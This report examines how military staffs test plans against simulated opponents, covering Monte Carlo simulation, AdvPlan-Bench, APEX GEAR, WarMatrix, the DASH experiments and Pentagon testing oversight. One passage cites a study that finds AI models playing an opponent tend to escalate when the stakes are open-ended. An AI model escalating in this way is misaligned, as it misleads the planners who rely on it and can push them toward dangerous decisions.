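A staff can test a course of action against a simulated opponent on a computer before anyone flies it. Officers have long tested plans by hand in wargames, moving pieces for both sides while umpires decide who won each encounter. Software can run the same plan thousands of times, but it needs an adversary model, which is a set of assumptions about the opponent's forces, positions and likely responses. Planners have to guess at much of what goes into that model.

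### Playing a plan forward

The program starts with a list of both sides' forces that gives each unit's position, its speed and what it can detect. Blue, the planners' own side, follows the plan, while a script or a second program controls Red, the opponent. The program then advances a clock in small steps. At each step it moves every unit, checks which units have come within range of the other side's sensors, and settles each encounter by a random draw.

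Suppose a reconnaissance flight must pass one enemy radar. Planners estimate a 0.3 chance that the radar detects the flight, a 0.5 chance that the enemy turns back a flight it has detected, and a 0.9 chance that a flight that gets through returns with a usable photograph. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.3, the radar detects the flight, and a second draw determines whether the enemy turns it back. A planner can calculate the overall chance of getting a usable photograph by hand, since it is just (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.765. Simulation becomes useful when events affect one another, for example when a late tanker delays the flight until an enemy patrol has arrived.

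A single run of a simulation shows only one possible outcome. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the run many times with new random numbers, which gives a distribution of outcomes. The distribution can be more informative than its average. For example, if a plan loses no aircraft in four runs and five aircraft in a fifth, the average loss is one aircraft, but no run ended with that loss.

The US armed forces use simulations at different scales. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022) describes AFSIM, which can follow individual aircraft, sensors and weapons. Analysts write scripts for each side's tactics, and a simulated unit can act on what its sensors have detected rather than on the true positions of all units. STORM is a coarser simulation that covers a whole theater. SPA's *The Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM)*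 lists exploring courses of action for operation plans as one of STORM's uses.

### Why more runs do not fix a wrong model

After 100 runs of the reconnaissance flight, the measured success rate will usually be within about 8 percentage points of the model's true rate of 76.5 percent. After 10,000 runs it will usually be within 0.8 points, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

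If the radar is better than the planners think and detects the flight with a chance of 0.6, the real chance of a photograph is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × 0.9, or 63 percent. The program, still using 0.3, will give about 76.5 percent however many times it runs. More runs reduce the random error in the estimate, but they don't correct errors in the model itself.

Planners can vary an uncertain input, for instance by running the plan with detection chances from 0.2 to 0.7. Davis, in *Exploratory Analysis*, complains that modellers too often suppress the uncertainty instead, for example by replacing chance effects with an average. But varying the inputs can't reveal a missing rule. If the program has no way for Red to attack a tanker base, the tankers will be safe in every run. Formal validation, which compares a simulation with evidence from outside it, may catch such a gap.

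Quantitative models, particularly the Defense Department's, forecast the 1991 Gulf War relatively poorly, according to The Dupuy Institute, which studies past combat. The political scientist John Mearsheimer came closer, with a fair estimate of how much better the coalition's forces were than Iraq's, although he too failed to foresee the long air campaign. Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, of the research organisation RAND, called the weak foundations of combat modelling the "base of sand" problem.

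### What planners don't know about the opponent

Some of the gaps are in things planners could, in principle, count. A list of 40 enemy aircraft does not show how many can fly tomorrow, and satellite images of 20 radar trucks do not show how many are decoys. A simulation can draw the number of real radars at random in each run, say from 10 to 20, so the results reflect the uncertainty. Someone still has to choose that range, and an upper limit of 20 does not allow for another five trucks hidden in barns.

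American planners may be especially likely to forget to give Red decoys if they seldom use decoys themselves. In ChinaTalk's *Kofman on Why Russia's Doing Badly*, a discussion with the military analyst Michael Kofman, the hosts say that Russia and Ukraine have rebuilt their armies around drones, deception and long-range strike, while the US military has "no culture of decoys".

An opponent's behaviour is harder to estimate than its numbers. Published doctrine describes how it intends to fight, but its commanders may ignore it. Willingness to take risks also matters, because a government that fears for its survival may accept losses that a simulated Red would avoid. Davis (1988), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*, warned that simple assessments left out surprise, deception, imperfect decisions and readiness. Two decades later, Davis was still criticising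 organisations for avoiding such "soft factors" and fixating on standard cases.

The opponent also changes after the first day, even if nobody on its side learns anything. Suppose half of Red's radar crews are careless and half are careful, and Blue's plan has an 80 percent chance of putting each careless crew out of action but only a 20 percent chance for each careful one. On the first day, Blue succeeds against half of the crews. Four out of five survivors are careful, so the same plan succeeds against only 32 percent of them on the second day. A simulation that gives every crew the average chance would predict 50 percent on both days. Real crews would also move, switch off their radars or copy whatever had worked for the survivors, which could lower the true figure further.

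### Old habits and predictable plans

Software can learn Red's behaviour from records of exercises and past wars, but it then predicts whatever was common in those records. If defenders switched on their radars at once in 36 of 40 exercises, a model trained on those exercises will predict the same about 90 percent of the time. A real opponent that has watched an earlier war may have decided to keep its radars off. Exercises also add bias when officers from the planners' side play Red, because they bring their own training to the part.

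Language models can play an opponent without records of that particular enemy, but they also have biases. *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) reports that AI models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. A simulated opponent with this bias could make a sound plan look too dangerous, or prepare a staff for a reckless enemy when the real one is patient.

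A real opponent studies Blue in return. Suppose a flight can take a northern or a southern route, and the opponent can watch only one. The flight's chance of success is 0.9 on the northern route and 0.7 on the southern if the route is unwatched, and 0.3 on either if it is watched. A program that ranks the routes by their chances when unwatched will choose north every day. Once the opponent notices and watches that route, the flight's chance of success falls to 0.3.

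If the planners instead choose at random, taking the northern route 40 percent of the time, the flight has a 0.54 chance whichever route the opponent watches. No other mix guarantees as much. Oddly, they should use the better route less often, because the opponent most wants to watch it. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) treats the problem as a game between two players and criticises earlier route planners for not anticipating how an informed opponent might adapt to the chosen route.

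An opponent can also set a trap for a predictable planner. In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated the stationing of 20 military assets across five locations. In their deceptive case, the planner believed there was a 95 percent chance of no threat anywhere and a 5 percent chance of a severe attack on the most valuable location. An ordinary optimiser put all the assets at that location. The plan's efficiency score fell as the simulated opponent became more likely to observe this and respond, and it was 64 percent lower when observation was certain. A robust optimiser, which repeatedly recalculated its plan against the opponent's expected reaction, lost only about 8 percent.

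In two other cases with a fully observant opponent, the robust version scored about 60 percent below the ordinary one. Norris and colleagues blame the repeated recalculation, which could settle on a bad plan or keep moving assets back toward the threatened location. So planning staff cannot assume a plan is safe just because the software that made it is called robust.

Corrupting the planner's data is a more direct method. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that opponents can use AI to produce synthetic images and forged documents for this purpose. If a simulation loads a false position, it will test every plan against that position, and the results will agree with each other despite the error.

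### Two plans and a doubtful adversary model

Suppose plan X has a 90 percent chance of success if the adversary model is right and a 30 percent chance if it is wrong. Plan Y has a 70 percent chance if the model is right and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong. A tool that simulates both plans with that model will rank X first, at about 90 percent to Y's 70. Over 10,000 runs, random variation is very unlikely to reverse that order.

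The choice depends on *p*, the probability that the adversary model is right. The expected value of X is 0.3 + 0.6*p*, and that of Y is 0.6 + 0.1*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.6, so X is better on average only if the model is more than 60 percent likely to be right. The simulation can't estimate *p* because it assumes the model is right. An intelligence officer, like the weather officer with the cloud forecast, only has to judge whether *p* is above 0.6.

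A commander can also choose without using *p*, by comparing the plans' worst cases or their regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the situation that turns out to be real. Y falls 0.2 short of X if the model is right, and X falls 0.3 short of Y if it is wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Expected value if *p* = 0.8 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
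| Plan X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plan Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At a *p* of 0.8, X has the higher expected value, but Y is better on worst case and regret. The ranked list doesn't show this disagreement. It also doesn't show that if the model is wrong, X's chance of success falls by two thirds and Y's by a seventh.

Expected value can mislead when many missions rely on the same adversary model. If a staff flies ten missions like X and *p* is 0.8, the expected number of successes is 7.8. But there is an 80 percent chance that the model is right and about nine missions succeed, and a 20 percent chance that it is wrong and about three do. Luck tends to even out over ten missions, but a wrong model affects all ten in the same direction. With Y, the staff can expect about seven successes or about six, depending on whether the model is right. A commander who needs to avoid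 a day with only three successes has a good reason to choose Y, even though its average is lower.

A weakness of the worst-case rule is that it depends on which cases the staff thought to include. Suppose someone adds a third possibility, a very strong opponent against whom X has a chance of 0.25 and Y 0.2. X now has the better worst case, by 0.05, although the two likelier cases are unchanged and Y still has the smaller maximum regret.

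The staff can also learn from the first result. If *p* is 0.8 and the first mission flown under plan X fails, the probability that the model is right drops to (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 36 percent. Because that is well below 60 percent, the staff should switch to Y after one failure, provided that Y is ready and the failure report is correct. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) similarly found that a planner that guarded against the same fixed set of threats throughout a simulated mission, whatever it observed, overestimated the risk and behaved too cautiously.

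Software can make this comparison on a large scale when there are more plans and more uncertainties. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) tested different stocks of air-launched munitions against many thousands of possible twenty-year series of campaigns, looking for a mix that did well across a wide range of them. That study was about what to buy. A staff planning the next day's flights has far less time, but it could run its two or three leading plans against a few deliberately different opponents and show the commander a column of results for each opponent.

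### AdvPlan-Bench

Planners can also go wrong by testing a plan against only one enemy reply. In *AdvPlan-Bench*, Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of replies matters. They generated 150 synthetic scenarios from five templates, including maritime interdiction, the suppression of air defences and a humanitarian evacuation. In each scenario, they fixed Blue's plan, drew between one and 16 random replies for Red, and kept the highest-scoring one. The score is the weighted sum of effectiveness, cost and risk from Vidra's *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*.

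Blue's advantage is (Blue's score − Red's score + 2) ÷ 4, so 0.5 means that the two plans are equally good.

| Replies drawn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of Red's best reply | 0.163 | 0.221 | 0.265 | 0.288 | 0.313 |
| Blue's advantage | 0.518 | 0.503 | 0.492 | 0.486 | 0.480 |

These figures imply that Blue's plans scored about 0.23 on average. They looked better than Red's when Red had a single random reply, but worse by the time Red had four tries.

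Kapanova and colleagues also ran a simple simulated contest between the two plans. Blue won 135 scenarios (90 percent) against a single reply and 123 (82 percent) against the best of eight replies. Results against the best of eight varied widely between templates. Blue won every maritime and humanitarian scenario, 67 percent of those about air defences and 47 percent of those that mixed several kinds of forces.

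The direction of the main result was predictable, because the highest of eight random numbers is on average higher than one random number. The scoring also limits what the search can find. The advantage is Blue's score minus Red's, so the strongest of Red's eight replies would be the strongest against any Blue plan. A real opponent would look for a reply that hurts the particular plan, for instance by attacking the one tanker it depends on. AdvPlan-Bench therefore measures how far a single reply can understate the opposition, but it does not select replies for how well they exploit a plan's weak points.

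The two measures sometimes differ on which opponent is harder. Kapanova and colleagues included a fixed program that stood in for a language model and wrote highly structured replies. Blue's advantage against it was 0.496, better than against the best of eight, yet Blue won only 70 percent of the contests. Winning a contest depends on a plan's coherence as well as its score, and the stand-in got full marks for coherence.

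Kapanova and colleagues also let five software agents propose Blue plans, had Red attack each one, and revised the best two in response. This raised Blue's advantage to 0.509 but did not improve its win rate, which was 81 percent, compared with 82 percent for the unrevised plans. They call the reduction in pressure from Red small and uncertain.

One useful finding was a bug in the program. It stored a setting for how each scenario was framed, for instance in Blue's favour, but never used it to generate a plan, so a test of the setting's influence returned exactly zero. A planning staff can run the same test on its own simulation by making a large change to an important input, such as the number of enemy aircraft, and checking that the result changes.

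Vidra found almost the same drop in 50 scenarios, from 92 to 82 percent of contests won. But the two papers share an author and a design, so the second result adds little independent support. Neither paper used real operational data, expert judges or a live language model. Kapanova and colleagues say their benchmark provides no evidence about the quality of real decisions.

### APEX GEAR

The Air Force's Fight Tonight program, which aims to shorten the time needed to make the master air attack plan, included testing against a simulated opponent from early on. BAE Systems received $17 million for a part called Plan Gaming and Outcome Analysis. MilitaryLeak's *BAE Systems to Develop Autonomy-based Video Game for Air Mission Planners* describes a tool that would generate many plans, then let planners explore possible futures and pick the most robust plan. A team led by Raytheon BBN won another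 contract, worth up to $25 million over three years. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Raytheon Intelligence & Space to gamify master air attack planning for USAF*, the team's software would play Red and Blue strategies against each other faster than real time.

BBN's work led to APEX GEAR, short for Air Plan Environment for Execution, Gaming, Exploration, Assessment, and Refinement. In September 2025, Montalbano reported that the prototype was already shortening decision timelines and producing more thorough plans. A video the laboratory released three months later, Law (2025), *APEX GEAR*, says the system gives air operations center staff several attack plan options "in minutes".

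These descriptions come from the developers and omit the size of the problems, the time a human staff took on the same ones, and how often the plans worked against a Red the developers had not designed. "More thorough" could mean that the plans cover more contingencies or only that they contain more detail. In July 2025 BBN received a further $33.7 million to link an integrated prototype to outside systems and support full-scale scenarios. EnvZone's *$33.7M Contract to RTX BBN Supports Cutting-Edge Scenario Planning for Air Operations* (2025) gives October 2027 as the expected end of that work, so results at the scale of a real campaign may not appear for some time.

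### WarMatrix and the Air Force's wargames

Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force official, said in January 2026 that preparing an Air Force wargame normally took six months to a year. After each move, experts sat around a table and decided who had won. In Heckmann (2026), *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*, he calls such a game a "'Monte Carlo' of one", a single run that might have been an outlier.

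In November 2025 the service had asked companies for much faster simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* reports that it wanted as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision, with an AI agent playing "every entity". Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system*, instead reports simulations running 10,000 times faster than real time. The first figure is a number of runs and the second is a speed. At 10,000 times real time, one simulated day takes about nine seconds, so 10,000 simulated days run one after another take a full day.

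The resulting system, WarMatrix, was first used operationally in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part and played more than six moves, each covering 24 simulated hours. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) says the system made scenarios faster to develop and decisions easier to trace, but gives no measure of whether its outcomes were realistic.

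The only published figure for its effect comes from a later briefing, the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, which states that more than 150 users demonstrated a 70 to 80 percent cut in the time needed to develop wargames and operation plans. AFSIM decided the outcome of every engagement. The slides put the old process at 12 to 18 months, so the new one could take two and a half to five and a half months, if that is the baseline. They do not explain how the time was measured, and the figure covers only preparation, so it is not evidence that the plans were better. The Air Force scheduled the first software release for winter 2026 and the second for spring 2027. It also plans to generate courses of action with game theory and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

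On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis office, said it would "definitely" use the same AI tools for Red as for Blue. This should produce a Red that searches harder for good replies than a tired officer would. It could also give Red the same assumptions as Blue, so neither side would try a move that the tools' designers had not imagined. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries may think differently and have different limits on their use of AI (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). The Air Force is working with intelligence agencies on these differences, but China has not recently fought a major regional war for them to observe.

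Niewood also said that the Air Force does not really know how to include the fog of war, even for its own side, and suggested that AI "personas" of commanders might help. AFSIM's developers advertise that it can represent fog of war, but they seem to mean that a simulated aircraft sees only what its sensors detect. Niewood probably meant how a commander misreads what the sensors report.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is building GenWar to make these simulations easier to use. GenWar translates plain instructions into the detailed inputs that AFSIM needs, and NextGen Defense reports that the laboratory is adapting its tools to model enemy behaviour on classified networks. If the translation drops a condition from the order, AFSIM will test a different plan from the one intended.

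The US Naval War College has found that more simulation also changes the wargame itself. Its Global 21 game involved over 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that the simulation needed exact positions, timings and speeds, which commanders at that level do not normally decide. The college had to add people to make those choices, and its analysts then had to separate the commanders' decisions from those made for the software. The college also tried using MAGE, an Air Force AI tool that the WarMatrix briefing includes in its design, to analyse the game as it ran. Compton and colleagues judged that such tools were improving but could not yet handle data this complex, partly because they had trouble telling important decisions from background noise.

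## Trials of the software against human planners

A simulation can show how a plan fares against a modelled opponent, but not whether a staff could have written a better one. The US Air Force has compared software with people more directly in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Programmers build a tool during each experiment, and serving battle managers solve simulated problems with and without it. The Air Force has not released the underlying data, and almost everything known about the results comes from its press articles and interviews with the officers in charge.

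The experiments all concern battle management, and their tasks come from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, a 2022 scheme that divides command work into 52 kinds of decision. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, thirteen of these belong to battle management, and the result of each is used in the next. A crew first decides what to do about an object, then which forces could do it, then what support those forces need. The model describes decisions that a person or a program could make and is not itself an AI, although some press reports describe it as one.

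### DASH-1: deciding what to do about an object

In April 2025, four companies and a team of military programmers built tools that recommended an action, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying whatever had appeared on the map. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. An Air Force colonel said its errors were "on par with human error".

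The order of the runs favoured the software. Everyone did the unaided run first, so the operators had already had practice when they received the tools. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* also describes this order. Starting half the crews with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice. Practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain, though probably not all of it.

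The sevenfold figure describes people working with software, while the other two describe the software's own output. If software produces three times as many valid solutions as a crew at the same error rate, it also produces three times as many invalid ones. For example, if a crew writes eight valid solutions and two invalid ones, the software would write 24 valid and six invalid, and someone would have to identify the invalid ones.

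### DASH-2: matching forces to targets

In July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools for the next decision, which the Air Force calls "match effectors". The solicitation, reposted by BidNet Direct, was for software that identifies and ranks units, aircraft or weapon systems that could achieve a given effect. When a battle manager received a tasking, the software returned a ranked list, often with reasons.

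The list could include ships, Army missile defences, satellites and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft. Several operators found this hard, and one told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*).

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment, said people had produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. These numbers, with two others from the same event, give four different speeds:

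| Basis | Calculation | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for the list | 960 s ÷ 8 s | 120 |
| Options per second | (10 ÷ 8) ÷ (3 ÷ 960) | 400 |
| Waiting time, using one operator's estimate of 10 minutes for people | 600 s ÷ 8 s | 75 |
| Statement by the officer in charge | none published | 16 |

The widely reported figure of 400 comes from multiplying the software's 120-fold speed advantage by ten thirds, because the software listed ten options and the human planners listed three. A commander who needs one good option gets it 120 times sooner, and the other nine help only if some of them are better.

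Col. John Ohlund, the officer in charge, gave the figure of 16 without explaining it. One guess is that a crew using the tool took one minute instead of 16 to reach a decision, including the time to read the list. If so, this is the most useful of the four numbers.

The reported numbers of options also differ. Claude counted ten options from the software and three from the humans, a ratio of about three to one. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two vendors each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which is roughly 300 per problem, or 100 times the humans' three. The tools may have differed a lot, or Claude may have counted only the options at the top of a list.

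No crew can read 6,000 options in an hour, since that would take 100 hours at one minute each. In practice people will look at the first few, so the most important figure is how often the top-ranked option was valid, which the Air Force has not published.

### One fault in many options

About 70 percent of one vendor's recommendations in DASH-2 were valid. Ohlund said a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share to more than 90 percent. The higher figure appears to be an estimate, since the published accounts do not mention a second run with the corrected software.

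The size of that expected gain shows that most of the errors had one cause, which weakens the case for long lists. Suppose each option has a 30 percent chance of being invalid. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten options on a list are invalid is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about six in a million. If instead one fault invalidates every option for certain kinds of problem, that chance is 30 percent.

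Claude gave an example of such a fault in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software could propose a weapon with an infrared (heat-detecting) sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Cloud can block the sensor, so every option that relied on that kind of weapon would fail. The software had left out a factor rather than invented one, although the headline calls this a hallucination. The weapon, the target and their pairing could all look correct on the screen. Claude told Breaking Defense that the errors were subtle rather than blatant, and he blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

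Some faults came from the data. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message, and he thought the Air Force could organise its data better. One company wanted to see the data before the event, while it was still writing its proposal.

The official article nevertheless described the software as about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the human plans often failed too. DASH-2's published results do not include a human score, but the human score in DASH-3's results is surprisingly low.

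### DASH-3: building the whole course of action

In September 2025, six companies and a military team worked on the third decision in the chain. According to the solicitation, which BidNet Direct reposted, the software starts with a main action and the forces matched to it. It then adds the supporting actions, puts them in order and accounts for where every participant ends up. For a bomber, the plan could include a route, a tanker, reconnaissance and protection from air defences.

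Joint Base San Antonio describes an earlier five-day event in which eight companies and a military team worked on the same task. Many vendors from DASH-2 returned for DASH-3. Some of the programmers may therefore have known the problem better than the operators did.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that American, Canadian and British operators typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and valid. The article also describes the software as up to 90 percent faster, although a drop from 19 minutes to less than one is a saving of about 95 percent.

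The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said his team had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. The operators had about 20 pages of briefing to absorb beforehand and an hour for the problems, and they had to work with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and performance data they knew. One was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no electronic warfare experience, though SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the group also included senior people.

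The software received the same 20 pages as the operators, and as Ohlund put it, "the computer does not forget". But the company whose program reached 97 percent had first cleaned up and translated the material for it. The published time of under a minute does not appear to include that work. The operators did not get the cleaned-up version, which might have helped them too.

An unfamiliar scenario is still a reasonable test, because crews in a real war would probably face forces and problems they had not trained for. But the experiment doesn't show that the tool would beat an experienced crew at planning an ordinary airstrike with the crew's own data.

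It also does not show that anyone had fixed the fault with cloudy weather. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand, a practice called white carding. The commander of the host squadron told SIGNAL Media that weather was an important part of DASH-3, whereas Ohlund said it was not a primary focus. Closing an airfield tests whether a tool can reroute aircraft, not whether it accounts for what a sensor can see through cloud.

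Ohlund also said his team had observed no hallucinations, but the Air Force has not published how many outputs the team checked. As a rule of thumb, if checkers find no errors in *n* independent outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 3 percent for 100 outputs and 0.3 percent for 1,000.

### What 97 percent viability means

A course of action is viable if the available forces could carry it out in the time and conditions given. A viable plan can still be a poor one, for example if it uses two tankers where one would do or takes a long route for no reason. The score also doesn't measure how likely the plan is to succeed against an opponent, and a program could score well by proposing only simple plans.

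Judges also have to decide how complete a plan must be to count as viable. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, though she may have been using one of the weaker tools. Judges who count an 80% solution as viable will report a much higher score than judges who require a finished plan. The Air Force has not published its scoring rules.

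The 48 percent is the share of the operators' options that were viable, so it probably does not mean that they failed at half of the problems. If a crew writes three options for a problem, as in DASH-2, and each has an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 percent, though the crew would still have to recognise it.

Comparing the best tool with typical human performance also exaggerates the difference. If seven tools each had a true viability rate of 80 percent and judges scored 30 options from each, the best of the seven would score about 89 percent on average by luck alone. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the typical tool with the typical crew, but the Air Force has not released the other tools' scores or the spread among the crews.

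If all seven tools were only as good as the typical human operator, at 48 percent, the best would score about 60 percent by luck under the same assumptions. The winning tool scored 97 percent, so luck doesn't explain the whole gap, and the tool probably did outperform the typical operator in that scenario. Its true rate is less certain. If, for example, the score came from 29 viable options out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 percent.

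The public accounts do not identify the people who judged viability or mention whether they knew which plans came from software. Judges who know may be more lenient toward the side they expect to win, or harsher on it. A program's list may also be longer and tidier than a hurried crew's, which could reveal its source even if the names were hidden. Someone would therefore have to copy all the plans into a common format, mix them and give them to experts who had not worked with any of the vendors. The experts should also report how often they agreed, since the planners who graded MA-Bench agreed only moderately.

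The solicitation for DASH-3 listed other measures the Air Force wanted, including how many decisions the combined team of people and software missed and how confident the operators were in the solutions. A count of missed decisions would be especially useful, because a crew busy choosing among many good options for one problem may overlook another. The published articles contain quotations about growing trust but no figures for either measure.

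### MASH and the sprint of July 2026

Choosing a course of action is one of the 13 steps in battle management, and an error at one step can cause errors in the next. In May 2026, the Air Force combined three of these steps in an experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation used three tools from different vendors, one for each of the decisions tested in 2025. An "orchestrator" built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools, and Space Force operators took part alongside Air Force battle managers.

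Errors can add up quickly in such a chain. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, the final result is right 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the time. At 97 percent per step, a 13-step chain would be right only 67 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a later tool or an operator may catch some errors. The viability rate at the end of the chain is therefore the most important number from MASH, but the Air Force has not published it.

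The main public figure comes from one participant, Capt. Adam Sochia. In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, he said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking, and could later do five or six in that time with the software. As in DASH-1, the team had a week of practice in between. Ohlund told DefenseScoop afterwards that the data analysis was still under way, and described only "initial trends" toward faster decisions and more options.

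Sochia counted completed taskings, so his gain of five or six times, though much smaller than 400, includes the time people spent reading, choosing and correcting, which a commander also has to wait for. It does not include the time needed to get permission. Ohlund noted that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber action and can only prepare the options for a general, who may take longer to decide than the software took to plan.

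Operators at MASH also served as the expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This helped the developers make rapid changes, but it made the evaluations a poor measure of the software, because the evaluators knew whose work they were judging and had helped to shape it.

In the next sprint, in July 2026, a member of the Space Force led the crew. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* lists its tasks as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenarios were running. They also set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, according to Henley in the same article. Such problems are closer to real command, but they make viability harder to score because experts can reasonably disagree. During the trials, software showed vendors and operators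 their performance figures, which helps a team improve but also encourages it to work toward the measure. The article gives no figures for speed or viability.

### How formal testing differs

Air Force articles describe the sprints as having "validated" a theory, a way of buying software and the capabilities themselves. The word has a narrower meaning in formal testing, where the Pentagon requires verification, validation and accreditation as three separate steps for models and simulations.

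In verification, testers check that the program does what its designers specified. In validation, they check that the specification matches the real world closely enough for the intended use. In accreditation, an official accepts the program for a stated purpose. A program that proposes an unsuitable weapon for a cloudy day could still pass verification if its designers never specified a rule about cloud. Validation should catch the omission if the testers include cloudy days. Accreditation for training exercises would not cover planning a real mission, where the same omission could kill people.

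In operational testing, which comes later, typical crews work under realistic conditions with the version the force intends to field, while testers independent of the developers record what happens. The DASH experiments differed in almost every respect, since the software was about two weeks old, the data were stand-ins and the developers were in the room. The 97 percent figure should therefore not be treated as an operational test result. The Air Force never presented the experiments as operational tests, and Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

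A test result also applies only to the version tested. If a tool solves 95 of 100 test problems both before and after an update, the update may still have corrected five old errors and introduced five new ones. Testers need to keep a fixed set of problems, run it after every change and compare the answers one by one. They also need some new problems each time, because developers who know the fixed set can tune the software to pass it.

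Retesting is more urgent for language models because vendors replace them often. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer works for models that do many tasks and change constantly. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt new leading models within 30 days of their release. Testers can run a model on a fixed set of problems overnight, but an operational test with crews normally takes far longer than a month to arrange.

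### Who tests decision aids

American rules are stricter for weapons than for software that advises people. The Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions, and senior officials must review certain kinds before the services develop or field them. The directive generally doesn't cover a planning tool that gives its recommendations to a staff rather than to a weapon. This is true even if the staff accepts nearly every recommendation within seconds, which in practice differs little from letting the tool direct the weapon.

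The department's responsible AI policy is broader and does cover decision aids, but GAO found that the office in charge of it had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Of the 64 efforts in the policy's implementation plan, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to help share experience across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

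The Pentagon has since changed the parent organisation's name from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the SIO. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the SIO to give the public more information, as its predecessor did.

DOT&E, the operational test office that found too little data to judge the new air operations center software, can examine command systems as well as weapons. However, it concentrates on programs on its oversight list. A two-week DASH prototype is not a program, so the office would probably look at a DASH tool only as part of a larger system, such as the next-generation air operations center.

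In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in DOT&E's authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which draws partly on a GAO audit, reports that the number had risen to 45 by that September. DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 in a year, partly because some programs had finished testing or ended. The list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route for fielding new equipment, and DOT&E staff warned GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required testing. GAO identified a risk but no case in which a faulty system had reached troops.

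The January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. The responsible AI policy is departmental policy, so the board may be able to waive its testing requirements. A decision aid could therefore reach a headquarters after company tests and a successful demonstration, but no independent operational test, and still comply with the rules.

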